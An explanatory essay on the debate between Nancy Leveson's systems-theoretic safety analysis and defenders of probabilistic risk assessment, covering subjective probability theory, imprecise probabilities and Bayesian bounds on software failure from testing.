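# Subjective probability and the defence of quantified risk for design and organizational hazards

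## What do Leveson and the defenders of probabilistic risk assessment disagree about?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured analysis of what can go wrong in a hazardous system, how likely it is and what would follow. Engineers first applied it to a large technology in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants. They have since applied it to spacecraft, waste repositories and plants that burn chemical weapons, often calling it quantitative risk assessment (QRA). It produces numbers, such as the expected frequency of severe damage to a reactor core, and a ranked list of the accident scenarios that contribute to them.

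Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) cannot give sound numbers for accidents caused by flawed designs, software or management. She thinks such accidents account for many, perhaps most, of the losses in complex modern systems. Defenders of PRA accept some of this but dispute what follows from it.

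### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A PRA answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has adopted these questions, which come from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, as its account of risk. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) describes how analysts answer them. They first specify the end states to avoid, such as harm to the public or the loss of a crew. For each end state they list initiating events, which are disturbances to normal operation that could lead to it if nothing contained them. They then use logic diagrams to trace the paths from initiating events to end states, and each complete path is an accident scenario. An event tree starts from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. A fault tree works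 backward from the failure of a safeguard to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The analysts use past experience and expert judgment to give each scenario a probability, and rank the scenarios by expected frequency. Independent experts then review the work, and Apostolakis thinks that results that have not passed such a review should not be used in decisions.

In an invented example, pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and the main relief valve sticks shut one time in a hundred. An operator then opens a backup valve, which is equally reliable. This sequence is expected to cause an explosion 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times per year, or once in 100,000 years. The multiplication is correct only if the valves fail independently. If one careless crew maintains both, the last factor must be the chance that the backup sticks given that the main valve already has.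 If that chance is one in ten, an explosion is ten times as likely as first calculated. Apostolakis notes that analysts pay particular attention to such common-cause failures.

### STAMP, STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson starts from a different model of accidents. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) proposes STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which treats safety as a problem of control. Operators, software, managers and regulators each have to keep some process within safe limits, and each acts on feedback about that process. An accident happens when their control is inadequate, and a broken part is one of several possible reasons for that.

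STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on this model. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook describes four steps. Analysts first identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a system state that will cause a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. Analysts then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Next they look for control actions that would be unsafe. Finally, they write scenarios explaining why a controller might take such an action, or why a safe command might not be carried out. None of the steps requires a probability. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, but for details they cite only presentations at MIT workshops.

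The extra scenarios matter most for design hazards, which are dangerous states that can arise from a wrong design or wrong requirements even when every part works as specified. Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave everything it controlled unchanged if any fault occurred in the plant. One day, a sensor indicated low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor. The computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, which more reliable parts would not have prevented.

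An organizational hazard is a dangerous state that arises from management decisions, incentives, staffing, communication or safety culture. Leveson's example is the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak in 1984 became the worst industrial accident in history. Under cost and political pressure, managers had shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. No single decision made the plant dangerous, but by the end, on her account, almost any slip could have set off the disaster. A similar leak had occurred the year before.

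### Two meanings of probability

"Probability" can mean a long-run frequency, the share of times an event happens when similar conditions recur many times. A valve that sticks ten times in a thousand tests has a frequency of about one in a hundred, whatever anyone believes. The word can also mean a degree of belief, how strongly a person expects something given what they know. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) treat subjective probability this way, as an expression of uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and distinguish it from the measurement of a physical property such as length.

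A design flaw shows the difference. The wiring of a particular control panel is either right or wrong, and it stays that way however often the same conditions are repeated. An engineer who has not seen the drawings can still put the chance of a mistake at one in twenty, and should revise that figure after looking at them.

Leveson and Thomas argue in terms of frequency. They write that failures must be stochastic, meaning that they follow a statistical pattern, before anyone can assign probabilities to them, and that software and humans do not satisfy this assumption. The objection is serious if probabilities are frequencies, but it fails if they are degrees of belief, since a person may be unsure what an entirely predictable program will do. Apostolakis relies on the same distinction when he considers the complaint that nobody can calculate realistic probabilities. He takes the critics to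 mean that analysts cannot divide failures by trials, and answers that well-defended systems seldom fail, so analysts have to use all the available information, including expert judgment. His answer leaves open whether that information is good enough, which is the subject of most of Leveson's case.

### Leveson's case against likelihood estimates

Leveson states her objection most compactly when discussing the risk matrix, a simpler tool than PRA. The matrix is a table that rates a hazard by a severity category and a likelihood category. In the US military's version, a catastrophic hazard counts as high risk if it is "occasional", serious if "remote" and only medium if "improbable", so the rating depends heavily on the choice of word. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson (2019) calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". She had already applied much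 of the same reasoning to PRA in *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012), though PRA is far more detailed than the matrix and need not share its weaknesses.

Leveson first objects to relying on historical data. People usually build a new system because the existing ones no longer meet their needs, so its technology, software and use differ from theirs. Good records exist mainly for standard components, so analysts are tempted to study component failures whether or not those are the main danger. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, when even a thousand aircraft flying day and night would have logged only about 336,000 hours. In *From Our Readers*, a letter defending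 PRA, Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002) agree that nobody should naively extrapolate old data. They propose reporting a range instead of a single figure, often spanning a factor of ten or more where knowledge has gaps.

The lack of failure history is a worse problem for software. Engineers can record how fast metal parts wear out, and they can install a second part in case the first fails. Software does not wear out. Its failures come from design mistakes, and a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Leveson argues that most of the mistakes that lead to accidents are in the requirements, so careful coding cannot prevent them. Her usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software treated a false signal from the landing legs as touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, as its requirements allowed. Apostolakis takes a similar view, and praises QRA analysts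 for not rushing to assign failure rates to software on dubious assumptions.

Leveson also argues, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, that organizations under pressure to save time and money drift towards the limits of safe operation. Staff skip a step, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. A risk estimate made at the start of operations may therefore no longer match how the plant is run, and on this view such estimates mostly understate the risk.

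Human judgment does not fill the gap well. Leveson cites research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people estimate risk. People treat an event as unlikely when they can't easily think of a cause, and they often stop searching once they have thought of one. They also give sudden, dramatic changes more weight than slow ones. Her remedy is a structured search for scenarios before anyone judges likelihood. This brings her close to her opponents, who recommend PRA for much the same reason. The psychological findings are a strong objection to a quick entry in a risk matrix, but a weaker one to an estimate based on months of documented analysis.

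Leveson's last argument concerns what analysts leave out. At Bhopal the vent scrubber, the flare tower, the water spouts, the refrigeration unit and various instruments were all out of operation at once. An analyst who treated these as independent failures and multiplied their probabilities would have found the combination too remote to consider, although they all stemmed from the same management. Leveson conjectures that an assessment would "most likely" have made this mistake; she cites no actual PRA of the plant. Vesely and colleagues reply that most good PRAs do model dependent failures, using parameters estimated from real occurrences.

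She has firmer evidence in an Air Force system much like the tank described earlier, with a main relief valve and a backup that the operator was to open if the main valve stuck. In an extensive PRA, the assessors had correctly judged it unlikely that both valves would fail together. One day the main valve stayed shut while its indicator lights showed it open, because the circuit detected only that power had reached the valve. The operator saw no reason to open the backup, and the system exploded. On the invented figures used above, even if both valves are as reliable as the analysts believed, such wiring changes the backup's factor from 0.01 to 1 and raises the expected frequency a hundredfold, to once in 1,000 years.

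Leveson concludes that if engineers knew enough about flaws of this sort to measure them, "it would be better to fix them than to try to measure them". This is hard to dispute for a known wiring mistake. It is less convincing in the many cases where engineers suspect that a design contains mistakes of some kind and must decide how much more checking to pay for.

### The Black Hawk and the naval vessel

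The 2019 paper also describes two cases from defence projects in which Leveson and her colleagues carried out STPA and compared the results with the official risk assessment. She calls this evidence anecdotal.

One project was the UH-60MU, an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessors rated loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and the only mitigations they considered were redundant hardware and rigorous software development. As explained above, neither protects against a wrong requirement. Using STPA, Leveson's group found what she describes as realistic and relatively likely scenarios for all the failures the assessors had dismissed as improbable. The group also examined hazards in which no part fails. In one scenario, a crew flying in poor visibility does not press the pedals far enough to counter the main rotor's torque, because the instruments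 work as intended but give too little feedback. Leveson adds that the official assessment left out the combination of circumstances behind a 1994 friendly-fire accident, in which communication broke down between a Black Hawk crew, controllers on a radar aircraft and F-15 pilots.

"Relatively likely" is itself a judgment of likelihood, made without a figure by people with a stake in the method, and Leveson gives no accident rate for the upgraded helicopter against which to check either side. But the comparison does show that the assessors arrived at "improbable" without considering whole classes of causes, which is a damaging finding even if the helicopter never crashes.

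The other project was a naval vessel with a software-intensive positioning system. Those responsible for it relied on the official assessment, ignored the STPA results and put the ship into operation. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine and suffered extensive damage. According to Leveson, the accident "sounds like" a scenario that the STPA analysts had identified. The match is striking, but it is weak evidence about which dangers are likely, because she does not say how many scenarios the analysts listed, and a long enough list will contain most of the accidents that later happen. A long list is not a serious fault if the method is meant to show engineers what to guard against.

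Leveson still wants engineers to rate hazards, but by the strength of the controls available against each one instead of by likelihood. Her recent language is also milder. In *Safety-III*, a paper addressed mainly to health care, Leveson (2026) describes the accuracy of calculated loss probabilities as "controversial", particularly for complex systems that adapt. She writes that a probabilistic definition of risk "is not emphasized" in her own approach, and that systems theory is meant to augment statistics and the study of separate components, not replace them. She still maintains that the assumptions behind those older techniques are seldom true of tightly coupled systems of people and machines, but her wording leaves room for PRA where the assumptions hold.

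### The replies, and whom they answered

Defenders of quantified risk have three main replies to arguments like these. First, an assessor can always state a degree of belief, because it expresses what the assessor knows and does not require a record of past accidents. Second, an assessment is valuable more for the structured process of finding, ranking and reviewing scenarios than for its final figure. Third, people who refuse to give numbers still judge likelihood when they decide which hazards deserve attention, but others cannot inspect those judgments.

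Some of the best-known defences of probabilistic risk assessment answer critics other than Leveson. Apostolakis responded to common criticisms, including that analysts care only about the final number and that NASA's estimates for the space shuttle had proved wrong. The critics he cites include the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the *San Francisco Chronicle*. He does not mention Leveson, although both were professors at MIT. The NRC's safety advisers had replied to the advocacy group in 2000, rejecting its claim that seriously flawed risk assessments were increasing the threat to the public.

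Vesely and colleagues, who worked for NASA and one of its contractors, wrote their letter in reply to Jack Crawford, who had spent 17 years assessing weapon systems in Britain and Australia. In *What's Wrong with the Numbers?*, Crawford (2001) quotes Leveson's complaint that analysts ignore management errors because they cannot measure them, and repeats her account of a release from a computer-controlled reactor. The letter therefore responds to some of her arguments indirectly. Crawford himself found PRA invaluable for comparing designs and would have given up only the claim that its numbers are probabilities of future events.

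The risk scientist Terje Aven and his co-authors address Leveson's work directly. Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016), in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, examine STAMP and STPA together with another systems method. They conclude that these approaches may reduce surprises by improving people's understanding of a system, but that decision-makers also need other methods. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective*, discusses a debate in which Leveson is a leading participant and observes that the literature on it deals with risk only to a limited degree. These criticisms concern whether STAMP is a sufficient basis for decisions, and they do not amount to a defence of PRA as analysts usually practise it.

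The two sides mostly agree on the facts about current practice. Apostolakis lists digital software failures, safety culture, and design and manufacturing errors among the things that QRAs handle badly or not at all, and he doubts that analysts will ever include safety culture. Leveson takes these gaps as a reason to distrust the calculated total, while Apostolakis takes them as a reason to make risk-informed decisions, in which the estimate is only one input alongside traditional safety requirements. The harder disagreement is over whether an assessor who knows that a model omits bad requirements and deteriorating management should put a probability on them anyway, and whether decision-makers would be better off having that probability.

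## Is a degree of belief always available?

Defenders of subjective probability think that an engineer with no failure data for a new design still has a probability to give, even if she says she has none, because her choices between bets would reveal it. This argument began in philosophy and mathematics, half a century before the Reactor Safety Study.

### From choices to numbers

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the argument in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He was responding to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that many probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey proposed to measure the strength of a belief by how far a person would act on it, and therefore by the odds they would accept in a bet on it. Someone who walks to the station is in effect betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they doubted it enough.

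The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed his theory independently of Ramsey and stated it in full in *La prévision* (1937). On his account, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage laid down conditions that he thought rational preferences between courses of action must meet. One is that a person can rank any two courses of action or is indifferent between them. Another is that an outcome common to two options should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if they had a single precise probability for every event.

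An interviewer might get a number from the engineer by offering her a choice between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the design turns out to be flawed, and the other pays $1,000 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She chooses the urn bet when 50 of the balls are red, but the design bet when only five are. The interviewer varies the number of red balls until the engineer has no preference between the bets. If that happens at 20, her degree of belief that the design is flawed is 0.2. Because the prize is the same for both bets, it does not matter how much she values money.

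The method works only if someone can settle the bet. Bedford, in *Unholy trinity*, requires a statement to have clear and operational truth conditions before anyone measures belief in it. "The design is flawed" does not meet this requirement, since almost every large design contains some mistake. "An inspection within two years will find a requirement that could let the tank explode" comes much closer. The engineer must also have no other stake in the answer. If she would lose her job when the flaw came to light, she might value the $1,000 more in that case, and her choices would exaggerate her belief. To avoid this problem, Ramsey based his measurements on propositions whose truth the person does not care about.

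### The sure loss

The interview yields one number at a time, so the engineer could give numbers that are inconsistent with each other. The theory therefore also requires coherence, meaning that a person's degrees of belief, taken together, must obey the rules of probability.

Suppose she sets a price of 0.2 on a ticket that pays 1 if the design is flawed and 0.7 on a ticket that pays 1 if it is not, and will buy or sell either ticket at its price. An opponent buys both from her for 0.9. Exactly one ticket wins, so she pays out 1 and loses 0.1 whether or not the design is flawed. If her prices had added up to 1.1, the opponent would have sold her both tickets, and she would again have lost 0.1. Only prices that add up to 1 protect her from a sure loss of this kind. An opponent can construct similar bets against anyone whose prices break the other rules of probability, but no combination of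 bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices follow all the rules.

The two tickets together are certain to pay 1, but the engineer has valued them at 0.9. Her numbers are therefore inconsistent, even if she never bets and nobody exploits them.

### How risk analysts took up the theory

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the theory in their account of what a risk analysis reports. They reserved the word "probability" for degrees of belief. They took it as an axiom that a person can compare any two meaningful statements and call one more likely or both equally likely. They imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons to turn such comparisons into numbers. A person about to draw one blindfolded has some confidence that it will be number 632 or lower, and Kaplan and Garrick defined that confidence as probability 0.632. Analysts can then use this scale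 for events that happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick answered the complaint that there is too little data for probabilities by saying that with insufficient data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

Apostolakis defended the same position in the journal *Science* in 1990. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, quote his statement that "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief". He regarded distinctions between kinds of probability as a convenience for people studying complex phenomena. His lecture notes for engineering students at MIT, *The Axioms of Rational Behavior* (2007), include the axiom that, given any two consequences, a decision-maker either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Few papers in the field explain what their probabilities mean, according to *How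 to define and interpret a probability in a risk and safety setting* (Aven and Reniers, 2013).

### What coherence leaves open

A colleague who assigns a probability of 0.001 to "flawed" and 0.999 to "not flawed" is as coherent as an engineer who assigns 0.2 and 0.8, because no opponent can guarantee a profit by betting against either of them. Coherence requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but it does not make them well founded.

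New evidence may not bring the two much closer. Bayes' theorem is the rule for turning a prior, the degree of belief before a piece of evidence, into a posterior, the degree of belief after it. Suppose a review catches such flaws nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the engineer's 0.2 falls to about 0.024 and her colleague's 0.001 to about 0.0001. Her odds on a flaw are about 250 times the colleague's both before and after the review.

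Following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, Kaplan and Garrick held that probabilities must be more than coherent, and that two rational people with identical information must assign the same ones. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) preferred the name "evidence-based" probability because he thought the evidence, not personality or opinion, fixes the number through Bayes' theorem. But the theorem only revises a prior the analyst already has, and the betting argument allows any coherent prior. De Finetti and Savage accepted that reasonable people could start from different priors.

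Kaplan's example shows why this matters for rare events. If a hundred laboratory mice receive a dose and none falls ill, the true rate of illness is almost certainly low, but the result does not show how low. An analyst who needs to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million would still depend heavily on the prior.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg attacked Savage's conditions in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One of his examples is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they prefer the bet whose chances they know.

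No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. Adding yellow to each side should not change that order, but the second choice reverses it. Ellsberg reported that several experts in decision theory, including Savage, kept to their choices after reconsidering them in light of the axioms.

The engineer may behave in the same way. She was indifferent between a bet on "flawed" and an urn with 20 red balls. If the interviewer had also asked about "not flawed", she might have been indifferent at 70 red balls, because she prefers betting on an urn whose contents she knows to betting either way on the design. Her two answers would then imply probabilities that add up to 0.9 instead of 1. An interviewer who asked only the first question would have recorded a precise belief of 0.2 without discovering that her other choices contradict it.

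The usual Bayesian reply is that these people are making a mistake. Savage's theory concerns how people should choose, so their choices do not refute it, just as errors in addition do not refute arithmetic. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa gave a good argument for this reply. Someone who dislikes betting on black can toss a coin to decide between black and yellow. Their chance of winning is then exactly one in three, whatever the mixture, which is the same as for red, so they gain nothing by insisting on red.

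Raiffa's argument may persuade the engineer to change her answers, but it does not show that she had a single degree of belief beforehand. The claim that a degree of belief is always available requires this if it is meant to describe real engineers.

### Ranges in place of points

The engineer can also keep her original caution without accepting a sure loss. The betting definition that Flage and colleagues give requires the assessor to take either side of a bet at the same price. Imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley developed at length in the 1990s, drops this requirement. The engineer might pay up to 0.2 for the ticket on "flawed" but refuse to sell it for less than 0.3. For "not flawed", she might pay up to 0.7 and sell for no less than 0.8. An opponent who buys both tickets from her pays 1.1 to receive 1, and one who sells her both receives 0.9 and must pay out 1.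 Nobody can exploit her, and her degree of belief in a flaw is a range from 0.2 to 0.3.

So the sure-loss argument shows that she must be consistent, but not that she must name a single number. To show that, a defender must also assume that she can always compare how likely two uncertain statements are. Kaplan and Garrick adopted this assumption as an axiom, but Keynes had denied it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He argued that when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that the decision to take an umbrella is then arbitrary.

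Bayesians answer that people still have to decide. Suppose an independent review of the design costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $4 million if there is a flaw. The review is worth buying if the probability of a flaw is above 0.25. A manager who can only put the probability between 0.2 and 0.3 cannot tell whether the review is worth buying, but must still either buy it or do without it. The need to decide is a good reason to want a single number, but it is weak proof that the manager already has one. Buying the review shows at most that the manager acted as if the probability were above 0.25, and they might have decided by tossing a coin.

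Ranges also cause practical problems. Flage and colleagues, who are open to using them, point out that an analyst who struggles to justify one number must now justify two. In their example, an analyst whose degree of belief that a quantity has a certain value is between 0.2 and 0.5 is more confident of it than of drawing a particular ball from five, and less confident than of drawing a particular ball from two. In their experience, assessors need a lot of training to think this way, and many doubt that the result is worth the effort.

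Sometimes, though, a range of probabilities follows from what experts know. They may agree on how likely a tank is to burst at each pressure, but only that the pressure will lie between two limits. The probabilities at those limits then give a range that all the experts can accept, although it may be very wide. Kaplan, by contrast, said he saw no deficiencies in the traditional ideas for newer theories to repair.

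### How much evidence lies behind the number

Keynes raised a separate difficulty about what he called the weight of evidence. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers and another holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing white is one-half in both cases, but a person has much more evidence about the first urn. The engineer's 0.2 could likewise come from a careful study of similar designs or from a guess.

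For a Bayesian, the amount of prior knowledge behind a probability affects how far it moves when new evidence arrives. Flage and colleagues discuss a notation from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who would write the probability of heads for an ordinary coin as 100/200 and the probability of success in a completely unfamiliar process as 1/2. The larger numbers represent more prior knowledge. After ten successes in a row for each, the probability rises to 110/210, or about 0.52, for the coin and to 11/12, or about 0.92, for the unfamiliar process.

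Kaplan and Garrick use a related idea to show how confident an analyst is in a risk estimate. The analyst imagines running the plant many times and draws a curve showing how probable each possible accident frequency is. The more the analyst knows, the narrower the curve. The method suits valves and pumps better than a single design, because any given flaw would be present in every copy of that design or in none. To obtain a frequency in between, the analyst has to imagine a population of similar designs, and the result then depends heavily on which designs count as similar.

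Flage and colleagues accept that probability alone may be enough when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision, since that person knows the evidence behind the number. But in most risk assessments an analyst passes the result to someone else, who cannot tell from "0.2" what kind of evidence produced it. Some risk scientists therefore want analysts to report a judgment of the strength of knowledge beside each probability.

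### Dangers nobody has listed

An interviewer can ask only about events that someone has described. Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, notes that a probability always refers to a specified event or type of event. Someone who knows how likely an electrical system is to fail may know nothing about how likely it is to start a fire. This resembles Leveson's concern about what analysts leave out.

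Kaplan and Garrick faced the same objection from critics of the Reactor Safety Study, who said they were worried about scenarios nobody had thought of. They answered by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and giving it a probability like the rest. This works in principle, because people can bet on whether an accident will follow a path that is not on the list. If the analysts fix the list on a certain date, anyone can later check whether one did.

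The difficulty is finding a good number. Kaplan and Garrick proposed starting with the evidence that no "other" scenario has yet occurred, since analysts would have added any such event to the list. But if analysts remove every event that happens from the "other" category, it will show no occurrences however dangerous the plants are. A fairer count would include all accidents that were missing from the list when they occurred.

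Suppose such a count finds no events in 1,000 years of plant operation. An analyst who began by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible would put the chance of an event in the next year at 1 in 1,002. An analyst whose prior favoured very low values could arrive at about 1 in 10,000. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly. A new design has no operating record, so the estimate depends entirely on the analyst's prior.

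Kaplan and Garrick also replied that every alternative to a nuclear reactor has unlisted scenarios of its own, so the incompleteness of an analysis cannot count against reactors alone. They were right that doing without a technology carries risks too. But the alternatives need not be equally uncertain, and people usually know more about how an old technology can fail.

### Beliefs that are hard to measure

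In their 2004 paper *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley defend precise probability but concede that people state it imprecisely. As Flage and colleagues describe this position, the procedures for obtaining probabilities are at fault, and the remedy is to improve them rather than replace probability.

If the engineer answers 0.2 on Monday and 0.3 on Friday, then, on this view, both figures are rough measurements of one belief. But she may have had no settled view until the interviewer asked, and formed a slightly different one each time. A Bayesian can say that the target is the belief she would hold after thinking through everything she knows. That is a reasonable aim for an interview, but reaching it takes a good deal of work, and nobody can check directly how close she has come.

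Very small probabilities are especially hard to obtain this way. An urn of 100 balls cannot represent a chance of one in 100,000, and few people could say whether they would rather bet on drawing the one red ball from 100,000 or bet on the design. Analysts therefore ask for larger probabilities and multiply them, as in the earlier example of the tank with two relief valves. This makes each question easier, but the errors multiply too. If each of three probabilities is too low by a factor of three, their product is too low by a factor of 27.

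### What this establishes against Leveson

The argument does answer Leveson and Thomas's objection that software failures are not stochastic. De Finetti explains in *Concerning Certainty and Uncertainty*, a chapter of his *Theory of Probability*, that uncertainty about the future would remain even in a fully determined world, because people would still lack complete knowledge of the starting conditions and could not carry out the necessary calculations. An engineer who cannot test a large program under all conditions is in the same position, and she can hold a degree of belief, or at least a range of degrees, about whether it will fail.

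Leveson's main objection, however, is that likelihood is impossible to predict accurately. A defender might reply that a degree of belief only describes the assessor's state of mind, so neither 0.2 nor 0.001 is inaccurate if the assessor sincerely holds it. This reply avoids the objection, but it would give a regulator who receives both figures no reason to rely on one rather than the other. To choose between them, the regulator would need to know what evidence each rests on and how well calibrated similar judgments have been, meaning how closely the stated probabilities have matched the frequency of the events.

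The Air Force assessment overlooked the misleading indicator lights, even though nothing suggests that its numbers were incoherent. Leveson can accept everything that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage proved and still object to relying on that assessment. But she can no longer rule out a number simply because no failure statistics support it. She has to show that informed judgments about design and management are too poor to use, which is a claim about how well assessors perform.

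## How can a probability be put on a design flaw?

Apostolakis, who defends PRA, concedes that software and design errors are among the things analysts handle badly or not at all. The software research he described in 2003 aimed to find out what kinds of failure a program can introduce, not how probable they are. In the meantime he relied on older safeguards, such as extensive testing, diverse software and trials of equipment under accident conditions. He took some encouragement from an NRC study of departures from the design basis (the requirements a plant's design has to meet) that nuclear plants reported in 1998. Only 1% had any safety significance. But these departures had already been found, in an industry with decades of operating experience, so the figure is weak evidence about undiscovered flaws in a new design.

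In a letter answering Crawford, Vesely and colleagues conceded that most PRAs model equipment that fails to operate, such as a pump that does not start, but leave out equipment that runs but fails to do its job. Examples are an air conditioner that does not cool the control room and a booster rocket with too little thrust to reach orbit. They argued that analysts can model these functional failures too, and that many nuclear PRAs include them. For instance, analysts calculate whether a valve can close against the pressure and flow of an accident. To do this, they need a model of how the equipment performs under different conditions and a statement of what performance the system requires.

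According to the letter, a PRA built only from component failure rates applies just to a system that has already worked or to a copy of one. This is close to Leveson's own complaint about using old data for new designs. Functional modelling lets a PRA cover more systems, but only to the extent that the analysts know what the system should do. For example, comparing the Mars Polar Lander's software with its written requirements would have revealed no shortfall.

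### Splitting the probability in two

Since a design flaw is either there or not, assessors need two numbers: the probability that the flaw exists, and the probability that it causes a failure on a given demand if it does. A demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act. If a sound design cannot fail in this way, the chance of such a failure on a demand is

P(failure) = P(flawed) × P(failure given flawed).

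The tank with two relief valves shows the difference this makes. The misleading indicator lights raised the backup's factor from 0.01 to 1. If an analyst had put the probability of such a wiring mistake at one in twenty before the accident, the backup's factor would have been 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06. An explosion would then have been expected once in 17,000 years instead of once in 100,000. The possible wiring mistake accounts for most of the 0.06, which is a good reason to check the drawings.

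However, the figure of 17,000 years does not describe any actual tank. The correct figure is 100,000 years if the wiring is right and 1,000 if it is wrong. If a company has fifty tanks built from the same drawings, either all of them are safe or all of them are dangerous.

The same scheme applies to software. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note that a program always fails in the same circumstances, but nobody knows beforehand what they are or when they will arise.

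### What 4,602 successful tests establish

Testing can reduce this uncertainty about software. Let *p* be the probability that a program fails on a randomly chosen demand, and suppose an assessor starts from a flat prior, treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the true value is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem weights each value of *p* by that chance, and the assessor's posterior belief that *p* is below some bound *b* works out as

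1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹.

With a flat prior, after 4,602 tests without a failure, the probability that the chance of failure per test is below 1 in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, or 99%. The flat prior has little effect on this result, since a classical statistician, who uses no prior, needs 4,603 tests without a failure for the same confidence.

Halving the bound on the failure probability doubles the number of tests needed. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 successful tests. For the most critical systems on airliners, regulators look for a failure rate of about one in a billion flight-hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing, or more than 500,000 years on a single rig.

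Bishop and colleagues attach two conditions to the calculation. The testers must recognize every failure when it happens, and each test must be as likely to come up as it would be in real use. The usual calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao show how to drop that assumption by building the assessor's doubts about it into a more cautious bound.

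An argument of this kind arose in the early 1990s over Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, ran on about 100,000 lines of code. The original requirement was a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000 per demand, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup without software could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Realistic statistical testing supported it only after they had licensed the reactor.

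### Starting from the worst prior

When there has been little testing, the prior matters a lot, and there are reasons to distrust an expert's. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. But a specialist in critical software sees few products in a career and seldom learns how reliable any of them was.

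Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements of belief from the assessor. The analyst then uses the prior that gives the worst result while remaining consistent with those statements. Suppose an assessor states only that they are 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case prior assigns 99% probability to a failure probability of 0.0005 and 1% to certain failure. The probability of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105. The 1% doubt contributes about twenty times as much to this result as the claim does. To justify a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 on this basis, an assessor would have to be 99.91% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, a requirement Bishop and colleagues regard as too severe to be of practical use.

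A few successful tests quickly lower the worst-case probability of failure, because a system that was certain to fail would have failed the first one. After 50 successes the worst case falls to 0.00057, but it can never fall below 0.0005 because the worst prior puts no belief in any lower value. To get below that floor, the assessor has to give some probability to the system having no dangerous faults. If that probability is 90%, 100 successes bring the worst case down to 0.00008. Experts may also find this probability easier to judge. An engineer can have grounds for thinking that a very simple program is completely correct, but it is hard to see what would persuade anyone that a complicated program has faults yet fails only once in ten million demands.

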